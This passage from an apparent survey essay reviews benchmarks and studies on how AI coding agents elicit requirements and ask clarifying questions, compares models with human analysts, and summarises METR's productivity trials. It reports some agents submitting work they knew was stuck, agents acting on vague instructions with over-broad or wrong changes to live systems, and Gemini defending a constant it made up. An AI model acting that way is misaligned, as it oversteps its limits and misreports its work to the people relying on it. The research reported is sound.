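- Forgotten requirements, about a third: the user had stated a requirement earlier and the final code left it out. In a messaging library, the user wanted a program to receive a notice whenever it lost its place in a queue. The agent later built a command for promoting one program over another, which didn't send the notice.
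- Misreadings and bad assumptions, about 14%: in one case the user said how to store a group of errors, and the agent stored the whole group as a single error.
- Requirements the user never revealed, about 12%: for the library catalogue Open Library, the user described a function that took two inputs, and the checks also called it with one.
- Regressions, which make up the rest: a later change broke something that had worked.

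GPT 5.5 was an awkward choice of judge because it was also one of the models being tested and had played the user in half the runs. But its labels are plausible, and they allow a rough correction. Requirements the user never revealed are a fault in the benchmark. If they caused 12% of Opus 4.8's failures, and those runs would otherwise have succeeded, its score would rise by about nine points to roughly 35%, still well below 50.7%.

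The agents seem to have understood the goal early. GPT 5.5 divided each task's instructions into 6 to 18 yes-or-no goals with weights totaling 100, and Sonnet 4.6 scored each agent's plan and every later version of its code against them. The best models' plans covered more than 80% of the goals before the user had corrected anything. On an Open Library task that asked for a better way to match imported authors with existing records, GPT 5.5's plan scored 96 and Gemini 3.5 Flash's scored 19. That request was already fairly detailed, though, and specified the order in which to try different kinds of match and what to do with new or conflicting identifiers. Sonnet 4.6 also tended to score plans more generously than code, which partly explains why most models' scores dropped when they produced a first version.

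By the end of their runs, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, yet each failed about three-quarters of the tasks or more. Almost every solution that passed the checks addressed at least 90% of the goals, but many that addressed every goal still failed.

This suggests that the agents had more trouble satisfying a growing list of requirements all at once than discovering them. It is only weak evidence that they are good at elicitation, though, because an agent could do well by listening carefully without ever asking a useful question. The user already knew every requirement and eventually volunteered most of them. It also discouraged questions by answering "your call" when asked about details and refusing to take several questions at once.

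### A more forthcoming user and a more demanding one

Gradual disclosure also explains less of the fall than it first appears to. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested a neutral user, who had the same task but was not told to withhold anything. In the networking task, this user gave the whole specification in the opening message, made one remark about the plan, and accepted the first version. With Opus 4.7 playing both users, Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks for the neutral user and 22.7% for the nitpicker, while GPT 5.5 solved 29.3% and 25.3%.

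Opus 4.8's score fell 21 points when it got the instructions through a cooperative user instead of reading them itself, and only another 7 points when the user held details back. The 7-point drop amounts to five tasks out of 75 and could be chance. The larger drop probably happened in part because a user who rephrases a specification can lose details that the checks test for. The neutral user was also probably too quick to approve the work. Both problems are familiar in human projects, where the person passing on the requirements often didn't write them.

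GPT 5.5 followed the description of the nitpicking user more closely than Opus 4.7 did. It usually revealed requirements over more messages and inspected most agents' files four or five times as often. When GPT 5.5 replaced Opus 4.7 as the user, Opus 4.8's sessions went from an average of 7 exchanges to 12, but it solved more of the tasks (30.7%). As an agent, GPT 5.5 did about as well with either user. This also suggests that a long exchange may do little harm if the reviewer is thorough and mentions everything that matters. In most runs, Kimi K2.6 submitted its work after the first correction, so its user rarely had the chance to raise the rest.

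### The information argument

These users had a complete specification to pass on, but many agents have to start from a sentence or two. In March 2026 Fang-Pen Lin argued that a short request cannot determine a detailed specification. Suppose a program involves 20 independent yes-or-no decisions, such as whether patients can cancel an appointment by text message, so that there are 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible programs. A request that settles eight of the decisions leaves 2¹² = 4,096 programs that satisfy it, and nobody can tell from the request alone which one the client wants.

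The argument is correct, but like the complaint that AI can't read minds, it applies equally to human engineers. It also ignores what the reader already knows. Someone who has worked in clinics will not think all 4,096 programs equally likely. If a reader can predict a decision correctly with probability p, the information still missing from it, in bits, is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

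For a decision equally likely to go either way, p is 0.5 and H is 1 bit. If the reader predicts correctly nine times in ten, H is about 0.47. The total uncertainty in the 12 open decisions is then 5.6 bits instead of 12, so a perfectly efficient questioner would need about six yes-or-no answers on average to settle them. A reader who asks nothing has a 28% chance (0.9¹²) of getting all 12 right. To raise that chance to 90% without asking, the reader would have to be right about 99.1% of the time on each decision.

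An agent can therefore fill the gap with good guesses, good questions or both. By this argument, an agent that does neither can't succeed. We need experiments to find out whether language models can do both well enough.

### Good guesses

In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 real sessions from SWE-chat and found that 56% of the opening instructions omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project itself.

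Their October 2026 benchmark, TiGanEval, tests whether agents make such inferences. In one example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that when a payment times out, the customer has usually been charged already and only the reply was lost. An agent that does exactly as asked will charge people twice. In Jackson's terms, the user has given a flawed S, and the agent has to find the missing piece of K in the records to see that S won't achieve R.

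The benchmark has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five requirements that an agent can discover from the code, the records or its own experiments. The opening instruction covers at most two of the five, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. When a submission fails, the simulated user learns of one visible consequence, such as a double charge, and writes a new instruction. The agent can submit up to four times.

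The success rates of eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instructions than with the complete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any model in SWE-INTERACT, lost 53 points. Allowing four submissions didn't close the gap. A prompt telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed, rather than as the whole job, raised the share of requirements met, a more lenient measure, by 16 to 34 points. In the failed runs, the agents often fixed only the case the user had reported and missed the general rule behind it. Other agents never opened the record that would have given them the answer, or ignored evidence in the output of their own experiments.

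Plans covered 80% of the hidden goals in SWE-INTERACT, but its tasks require a different kind of guess from TiGanEval's. An agent that has seen thousands of similar features can predict much of what a feature for matching authors should do. In the payment task, the agent has to doubt the user's explanation and look for facts that contradict it, as a good engineer would. TiGanEval also counts a task as a success only if the agent meets all five requirements, so two or three good inferences aren't enough. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol had access to all the evidence it needed and often failed to use it.

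### Whether agents know when to ask

Some details can't be guessed. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, built a test entirely from such details. They took 150 programming tasks and 150 that involve writing database queries, and had people insert three to five "blockers" into each. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, a task may involve finding "quick pit stops" in motor racing without a definition of "quick". Reviewers rejected any blocker that an agent could resolve by searching or by a lucky guess.

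The agent has a tool for asking a human questions, but another language model plays the human, using a list of the blockers and their answers. This model gives the listed answer when a question matches a blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Most blockers become apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had to ask its questions from the written task alone.

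Each model had three attempts at a task and needed only one success:

| Model | Programming: all facts given | Programming: must ask | Programming: blockers resolved | Databases: all facts given | Databases: must ask | Databases: blockers resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
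| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |

The success rates understate how well the agents asked questions, because a single unresolved blocker fails a task. The average task has 3.8 blockers. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each one would resolve them all about 15% of the time, and would have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to Opus 4.6's result on databases. On programming tasks, where the agents resolved about a quarter to a third of the blockers, the same calculation gives success rates of a few percent.

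An agent could resolve more blockers by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also score the questions. Recall is the share of blockers the agent resolves, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a blocker. They combine the two in a measure they call Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers with 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. Opus 4.6 had the best score, 57.5% on databases. It scored only 29.9% on programming tasks because nearly three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant.

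The models failed in different ways. OpenAI's two models seldom detected that anything was missing and continued with wrong assumptions. Opus 4.6 was more likely to detect this, but in 45% of one class of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

Models do far better when the gap in the requirements is obvious and they have been told to ask about it. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) took 750 short, self-contained programming problems and made three unclear versions of each: one without its goal, one without some technical conditions, and one with a vague word in place of a precise one. The instructions encouraged models to ask questions. OpenAI's GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing conditions, taking 1.5 turns on average for each, and Claude Opus 4.1 recovered 93.0% in 1.9 turns. CodeLlama, a much older model, recovered only 38.5%.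 When GPT-4o answered without asking questions, it solved 89.0% of the clear problems it was given but only 8.9% of the unclear ones, as the information argument would predict.

Together, HiL-Bench and ClarEval suggest that models can formulate sensible questions but lack the habit of stopping mid-task to ask them when they find that something is missing. Professionals acquire this habit partly by suffering the consequences of not asking, which may be why agents trained mainly to finish tasks don't have it.

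Wrong guesses can also do damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on jobs involved in releasing and running software, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 such jobs, each with 32 versions of the instruction. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and how much harm a mistake could do.

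The agents asked a question in 1.7% (DeepSeek-v4) to 44.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code) of runs. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or more than they should have in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases, or 27% to 46% of all runs. How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. The share of actions that were correct and went no further than they should have was 67.9% when the instruction named the target exactly, but only 8.6% when several objects fitted the description. The possible harm made almost no difference to whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of low-risk runs and 64.0% of high-risk ones. An experienced engineer would surely hesitate more before changing a live system.

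Ji and colleagues tested mostly small models, so the error rates they found may not apply to the best agents. But their comparison of the software around the model probably does. The same small OpenAI model asked questions in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and 10.5% of runs in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it. If so, some of the failure to ask results from a product decision that a company could quickly reverse.

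### Training a model to ask

Training can also improve a model's questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model called CLARITI to question the person who reports a bug. A separate coding agent then tries to fix the bug.

The researchers first tested which missing facts matter. They took bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source programs, and had GPT-5 rewrite them without certain kinds of information. The agent fixed 43.8% of the bugs with the full reports and 23.7% with the shortened ones. To estimate how much each kind of information contributed, they used Shapley values, which average the difference that one kind makes over all combinations of the others. Information about the error itself, such as the message the program printed, appeared most valuable, followed by suggestions about how to fix it. The uncertainty ranges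 overlap, so this order is tentative.

They then looked at which questions a person could answer. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Users can say which version of Python they have or paste in an error message, but few can explain the order in which parts of a program run.

Both findings went into the training of Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The model first studied 3,000 examples of questions. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model wrote sets of questions for 1,000 other reports and received a higher reward for better sets. The reward is the average of four scores:

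r = ¼ (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄)

- r₁ is the share of questions that the report has not already answered.
- r₂ is the share that are neither repetitive nor so general that they would suit any report.
- r₃ is the share that the user can answer.
- r₄ is the average value of the information requested, with questions about the error worth the most.

The order matters because a set of questions that does badly on one score receives no reward and isn't scored on the next. Without this rule, the model could earn a high r₃ by asking for things the user had just said. Rewarding the model for fixed bugs would have been more direct, but the coding agent would have had to attempt a repair after every set of questions, which would have taken too much compute.

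The final test used 250 shortened reports, with one round of questions before the agent started work:

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. It fixed three more bugs (1.2 points), too few to call it better. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe its fix rate as 88% of the rate with full reports, but the agent could fix 22.4% of the bugs without asking any questions. Shortening the reports lowered the fix rate by 19.2 points. CLARITI's questions recovered 14.4 of those points, or 75%, and GPT-5's recovered 69%.

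The savings came mainly from asking about the right things. CLARITI asked about the error in 26.4% of its questions, and GPT-5 in 10.2%. When CLARITI was trained without r₃, its success rate fell to 24.4%, barely above the rate with no questions at all. Questions the user can't answer apparently do some harm, perhaps by cluttering the information the agent has to read. GPT-5 still did better where spotting the missing information required a deep understanding of the code.

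Two other groups have had similar success. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on HiL-Bench tasks. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each that didn't, and a final reward based on the share of blockers it found. After training, it asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so what it learned wasn't specific to one kind of task.

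In October 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, went further and trained a model to ask only when the answer would improve the result. Their example is an assistant choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about the traveller, but it wouldn't help with the choice. Asking about the latest acceptable arrival time might. They define the value of asking question z at a point h in the conversation as:

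g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Q is the average result when the agent asks question z, and V is the average result when it continues as it chooses. The method estimates the difference by running the rest of the conversation several times each way from the same point. The value of a question can change as the agent improves, so this measurement is repeated during training. The 4-billion-parameter model trained this way had the highest average score in all ten test settings. These involve travel, customer service and similar tasks, so we don't yet know how well the method works for software.

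These results weaken the ten-year version of the sceptics' claim, since small models learned in a single round of training to do something that the leading models did badly. But all three methods need a hidden answer to measure questions against, which is either a full bug report, a list of blockers or the goal given to a simulated user. They can teach a model to recover what somebody already knows, but they give it no credit for a question that would help a client discover a requirement no one has yet formulated.

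## Models against human analysts at finding out what software should do

SWE-INTERACT's simulated user began with a complete list of requirements. In many real projects, nobody has such a list at the start, so an analyst has to work it out with the stakeholders, the people who will use the software, pay for it or live with its effects. The analyst needs different skills to write a plausible requirements document, ask a good next question, and discover that the stated problem is the wrong one. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test language models on parts of this job. Models already write good documents, but the results on asking questions are mixed, and none of these studies tests whether a model can discover that the stated problem is the wrong one.

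### How analysts find requirements

Analysts usually start with interviews. They prepare some questions and add others based on the answers, because a first account of a job is rarely complete. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, point out that people can become less aware of how they do something as they get better at it. Analysts therefore also watch people at work and look for the paper notes and workarounds that staff no longer think to mention. Later they show people a prototype, a rough version of the software, because people find it easier to object to a screen than to describe one from nothing.

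Stakeholders also disagree. A clinic manager may want receptionists to record a reason for every missed appointment, while the receptionists want less typing when patients are queuing. More interviews won't settle this, so the analyst has to find out what the manager needs the reasons for and look for an arrangement both sides can accept. If that fails, the analyst has to get a decision from someone entitled to make it.

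*LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a need that no interviewee stated. An employee at the security company eSentire explained how team leads assess their staff and asked for software to bring all the performance information together. The leads were also spending two hours a month per staff member listening to recorded calls. After reading the interview transcript, a language model suggested software to transcribe the calls and pick out the ones worth hearing. This need is plausible but unconfirmed, because only the model suggested it.

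### GPT-4 and freelancers given the same idea

*Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (Hymel and Johnson, 2025) makes the most direct comparison with human experts. People who wanted a piece of software described it in a web form. OpenAI's GPT-4 and a freelancer from the hiring site Upwork, who listed skills in requirements and project management, each turned the description into a list of features grouped by category. GPT-4 got a single prompt, while the freelancer had one hour and was told not to use AI. The person who had submitted the idea then rated both lists without being told who had written which.

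| | GPT-4 | Freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| Average match with the original idea, out of 10 | 8.45 | 7.35 |
| Variance of that score | 1.84 | 5.23 |
| Average number of features | 38 | 33 |
| Cost per list | $0.06 | $100 |

When each judge's two scores are compared, GPT-4's lists scored 1.12 points higher on average. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result on completeness is much weaker. Judges could rate a list "not", "fairly" or "fully" complete, and GPT-4's share of "fairly complete" ratings was 10.2 percentage points higher, a difference of about five people among roughly 50 judges. The overall difference in completeness ratings was far from statistically significant (p = 0.877).

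Some details of the design favoured GPT-4. Its list was always labelled "Document 01", so any tendency to prefer the first document would have helped it. GPT-4 was also told to list at least 40 features, while the freelancers had to write at least 20. Prejudice against AI may have hurt GPT-4, because the judges gave an average of 8.52 to lists they believed a person had written and 7.38 to lists they attributed to AI. But they may have assumed that the better list was the human one.

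The larger problem is that neither side did any elicitation. When freelancers had questions about a project, Hymel and Johnson told them that no more information was available and to use their best guess. The researchers acknowledge that the real process usually takes weeks or months of discussion. The experiment left out interviews, observation and negotiation, and compared the two sides only at writing up an idea that the client had already put into words.

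The judges also rated how well each list matched their "initial idea". An analyst who realised the idea was a mistake and wrote a list for something better would have lost points. Nobody built or used any of the software, so the scores could not reflect missing requirements that would become obvious in the first week of use. Hymel and Johnson worked for Crowdbotics, which sells tools for developing apps and paid for the study.

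GPT-4 could probably write a first draft that clients liked at least as much as an hour of a freelancer's work. The freelancers' scores varied widely, so the best of them may well have done better than GPT-4. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer models are unlikely to be worse at this.

### Agent4RE and 50 real specifications

Besides asking clients for their opinions, researchers can judge a requirements document by comparing it with one that professionals wrote for the same project. In *Agent4RE*, Tang, Li and Runkler (2026) collected 50 specifications by experienced engineers, typically about 20 pages long, for online shops, control systems and other software. People then wrote a short description of each project, and language models had to produce a full specification from the description alone.

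Agent4RE divides the work among several agents:

1. One agent summarises the project.
2. An interviewer agent puts questions to a second agent that plays the stakeholder. They can go on for ten rounds, but the larger models stopped after about two and a half.
3. Another agent writes the specification from a report of the interview.
4. In two of the three versions of the system, a further agent suggests improvements and the writer revises the document. In one of these versions, human engineers add hints of their own.

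The agent playing the stakeholder had never seen the original specification, so when the interviewer asked what the client wanted, it made up an answer from the summary and its general knowledge. The interview could therefore reveal likely requirements for that type of project, but not what this particular client wanted.

Three software developers with two to three years of industry experience compared each document with the original and rated it from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Language models did the same. The table gives the scores when GPT-5 ran the agents, and a computed measure of how similar the document's meaning was to the original's, where 1 means identical.

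| Method | Developers | GPT-4.1 as judge | GPT-5 as judge | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set of standard prompts | 2.13 | 3.28 | 2.24 | 0.378 |
| iReDev, an earlier group of agents | 2.87 | 3.88 | 2.62 | 0.374 |
| Agent4RE without revision | 2.92 | 3.94 | 2.76 | 0.370 |
| Agent4RE revising its own work | 3.12 | 4.00 | 2.82 | 0.319 |
| Agent4RE with human hints | 3.29 | 4.00 | 2.78 | 0.310 |

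The top score of 3.29 should be discounted somewhat, because the engineers who gave the hints could see the original specification. Without their help, the best score was 3.12, slightly above the level that the rating guide calls "good". The developers who gave the ratings had also written the short descriptions. The model judges disagree so much that their absolute scores mean little. For example, GPT-4.1 gave perfect marks to the same self-revised documents that GPT-5 rated at 2.82.

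Revision made the documents look better to the developers but lowered their measured similarity to the originals. Tang and colleagues suspect that the models changed the content while polishing it. That would be a serious fault in a requirements document, since a client could approve a well-organised description of the wrong system. But the similarity score also fell when people who knew the original gave hints, so the drop may partly reflect changes in length or format.

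No human analyst wrote a specification from the same short descriptions. An analyst with one paragraph and no client to talk to would also have had to guess and might not have scored much above 3.

### Asking the next question

Shen and colleagues compared individual follow-up questions from human interviewers and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They hired four students with training in requirements interviews and at least two years of full-time software work to interview people about how they find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. The researchers then took 20 points in the transcripts where an interviewer had asked a follow-up question and had GPT-4o write its own question for each. Raters recruited online saw either the human questions or the model's. On a six-point scale, they rated GPT-4o's questions about 0.2 points higher for relevance, clarity and how informative the answer was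 likely to be, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

In a second experiment, GPT-4o and an analyst with three years' experience each wrote questions designed to avoid a particular mistake, such as accepting an unclear answer or failing to draw out tacit knowledge. The raters preferred GPT-4o's question in 87 of 128 pairs. GPT-4o clearly beat this one analyst, but nobody put the new questions to an interviewee. The raters therefore had to guess which question would produce a useful answer, and they may have favored good phrasing.

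In *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025), GPT-4o conducted 33 text interviews from start to finish, mostly with computer science students who had read a page about a business and played its owner or manager. The business was either a hair and nail salon that needed a booking system or a group of three ski resorts. GPT-4o worked from a three-sentence prompt in half the interviews and from a long guide to good interviewing in the rest.

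The study compared GPT-4o's interviews with 18 earlier ones by university students whose training was based on common interviewing mistakes. Reviewers rated how often each kind of mistake occurred, and GPT-4o made about as many as the students. It was better at summing up and asking which features mattered most. Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing a model with trained analysts, but the interviewers were students rather than professionals, and the stakeholders were playing a role.

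Korn and colleagues also counted how many requirements the interviews uncovered from their list of 8 for the salon and 12 for the resorts. With the short prompt, GPT-4o fully uncovered 60.9% and partly uncovered another 12.8%. They didn't do the same count for the human interviewers, so GPT-4o and the humans can't be compared on this measure. With the long guide, GPT-4o made fewer mistakes but also uncovered fewer requirements, which suggests that ratings of interviewing technique are a poor substitute for checking what the interviewer learned.

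One exchange shows a problem that such counts can hide. GPT-4o asked an interviewee to describe how a customer would make a booking. The interviewee was unsure and asked for help, so GPT-4o wrote the steps itself. Human analysts also make suggestions, but a good one would later check them against how customers actually book, perhaps with a prototype. Without that check, the interviewer's guess goes into the document as the client's requirement.

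Newer models did much worse with a less talkative interviewee. In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) had seven models interview a simulated user about each of 101 websites. The user opened with a sentence or two and withheld an average of six requirements, revealing each only when asked a relevant question. The models could ask up to 20 questions, one at a time.

DeepSeek V3.2 did best and uncovered 32% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.2 used almost all its turns and uncovered 13%, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after about six turns with 8%. Almost all the models uncovered about 1% or less of the requirements for the site's visual style.

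This result and GPT-4o's 61% come from different kinds of test, so the lower score doesn't show a decline. In the GPT-4o test, the students could volunteer information, and their lists contained only the main requirements of each business. Jin and colleagues left the main functions in the opening request and tested the details. They scored no human interviewers, but a professional web designer would almost certainly ask about colours or layout. Because such questions are routine, a short checklist in the prompt would probably remove much of this weakness. Stopping early looks harder to fix with a prompt, though training like that used for CLARITI and CLEAT might help.

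The GPT-4o interviews already count against the in-principle version of the sceptics' claim, at least for needs that people can state when asked. Models can also interview more people, an advantage that the scores in these studies don't measure. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) points out that people can open a link and speak to an AI interviewer without making an appointment. A human analyst might have time to interview ten of a hospital's nurses. A model could interview all of them, but that would also produce far more conflicting answers to settle.

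### Unstated needs and flawed proposals

The call-recording idea at eSentire was one of 104 unstated needs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed. The model worked from transcripts of 12 hour-long interviews, which eSentire staff had conducted, and a list of the company's software and what each program could do. Two eSentire experts who did not help write the paper judged whether each proposal would save time. They rated 73% and 77% of the proposals as saving a moderate or large amount of time, and 9% and 15% as taking longer than doing the work by hand. They said many of the proposals were new to them.

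These are estimates, because the company didn't build the proposed tools as part of the study. Sivakumar and colleagues also didn't ask human analysts to list unstated needs from the same transcripts. Still, much of what sceptics say models can't do is notice problems that people describe but don't ask anyone to solve. A mid-sized model from 2025 did this well enough to interest people who knew the company.

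However, the model's instructions required each proposal to explain how "automating" some activity would help, so the model could suggest a faster way to produce a report but could not suggest dropping a report that nobody needed.

*SpecBench* tests whether agents can find faults in other people's design proposals. Its tasks come from five open-source projects, including Rust and Kubernetes (a system that runs software across many machines). People who want a major change to these projects publish a design proposal, and experienced maintainers criticise it in public. The agent receives the original proposal, the code as it stood at the time and the discussions of earlier proposals. It has to list what is missing, ambiguous, inconsistent or incorrect in the proposal.

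The score depends on how many of the maintainers' criticisms the agent finds, with the more important ones counting double. If the maintainers raised ten, the agent may list up to 13. Two language models each compare the lists twice, and a match counts if it appears in at least three of the four comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best score, 44.4%, though it was also one of the two models comparing the lists.

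*SpecBench* has no human score, so it is unclear whether a maintainer would do better than 44.4%. The list of correct answers pools the criticisms of everyone who took part in a discussion, so one maintainer working alone would probably miss some too. An agent also gets no credit for finding a real flaw that all the maintainers overlooked. The result is consistent with an agent that would be useful as an extra reviewer but not yet reliable enough to be a project's only one.

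### Discovering that the stated problem is the wrong one

All the proposals in *SpecBench* were eventually accepted, so an agent never had to conclude that a project should drop an idea. The other studies also rule out that conclusion. GPT-4 and the freelancers had to produce a minimum number of features, and Agent4RE had to fill in a standard template. The simulated website owners had fixed lists of wishes, so questions could not change what they wanted. TiGanEval's task about retrying payments comes closer to testing this, but the online shop had a checkout problem that needed fixing.

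Expert analysts sometimes help most by changing the question. The programmer whose questions led a team to drop its Covid survey would have scored zero in any of these experiments. A fair test could start from real requests that later proved mistaken, give a model and a trained analyst the same access to the staff and their records, and accept "don't build this" as an answer. The story about the legal terms suggests that human analysts might not do very well on it either.

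## The METR trials: experienced maintainers working in their own code

Maintainers, who look after an existing program and decide which changes go into it, rarely need to ask anyone what it is for. After several years they know where a new feature belongs and which odd-looking line keeps an old user's data working. Naur called this understanding the theory of the program and doubted that anyone could rebuild it from documents. METR has run two trials of how much AI helps developers who already have this understanding. In the first, in early 2025, AI made their tasks take 19% longer. In the second, which began that August, AI probably saved them time, but so many developers objected to working without it that METR could not say how much.

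### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do 246 real tasks in large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The projects were on average ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code.

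Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, split them into tasks of about two hours or less, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the developer could use AI on. For those tasks, developers could use any AI tool, or none if it seemed unhelpful. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. For the other tasks, they had to work without generative AI. The developers put their finished code through the project's usual review and recorded the time they had spent, including time on corrections.

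The developers chose their tasks before the random draw, so AI could not improve the result by producing longer code or splitting one job into several, as it can in studies that count lines of code or changes submitted.

The simplest estimate divides the average time with AI by the average time without it, which gives an increase of 34%. But by chance the AI tasks looked slightly harder. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for them without AI, against 106 for the others. Becker and colleagues therefore fitted this equation:

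log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. F is the forecast time for the task without AI, used as a measure of difficulty, and ε is the unexplained variation. Because the equation uses logarithms, allowing AI multiplies the expected time by e^β. The estimated increase of 19% corresponds to a β of about 0.174, since e^0.174 is about 1.19.

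The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. It treats the 246 tasks as independent, although only 16 people did them, so it may be somewhat too narrow. The estimate changed little when the researchers used other methods. On the tasks with screen recordings, for example, the increase was 25% when measured by the length of the recordings and 24% when measured by the developers' own time records.

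The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so they misjudged the effect of AI rather than their work in general. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

### Why AI slowed the developers down

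Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes. They found evidence for five, could not settle nine, and found evidence against six, including cheating and the use of outdated models. The five likely causes were the developers' excessive optimism about AI, their familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, the AI's unreliable output, and project knowledge that nobody had written down.

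The developers' optimism matters because they were free to stop using AI, but few seem to have noticed that it was wasting their time. They lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. One developer who had never worked with Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone records a change, estimated that a task involving them would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said an agent could not possibly do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

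The evidence on unwritten knowledge comes from developers' reports. One compared the AI to a new contributor and complained that it made edits in the wrong places. Another explained that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older versions, which the model could not infer because it lacked the team's knowledge of what data would pass through the code. Such knowledge is a very local form of domain knowledge, Jackson's K. The reports are plausible, but the trial did not measure how much unwritten knowledge each task needed, so we can't tell how much of the 19% it explains.

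Because the developers had high standards, the AI's unreliable output took them more time to check and fix. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line it wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. In the recorded AI tasks, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

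One participant was the only active maintainer of jsdom, which reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript and has about a million lines of code. He did nine tasks with AI and ten without. When he had an agent write a large number of tests, it did not follow the project's conventions, such as linking each test to the bug report behind it, even though the neighbouring folders were full of examples. He expected this job to take an hour, but it took four hours and 20 minutes.

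On another task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a new kind of web-page style rule a numbered constant that it had made up. Older rules have such constants, but the current web standard gives none to the newer ones. When he objected, Gemini's replies defended the constant.

The example tests and the standard were both available in writing, so neither mistake came from a lack of tacit knowledge. The agent either didn't look at them or gave them less weight than the habits it had learned in training. The maintainer could have written a file of standing instructions for the agent, but he judged that it wasn't worth the effort for nine tasks.

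### The follow-up trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The new developers' projects were more varied and included smaller and younger ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and said these results were not a reliable measure of AI's current effect.

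| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero. TFD (2026) analysed the same data separately in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. That suggests the developers' expectations had some basis this time.

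The main problem was who took part and which tasks they brought. According to METR (2026), a growing share of developers did not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks of their own choosing. The lower pay probably put some people off too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

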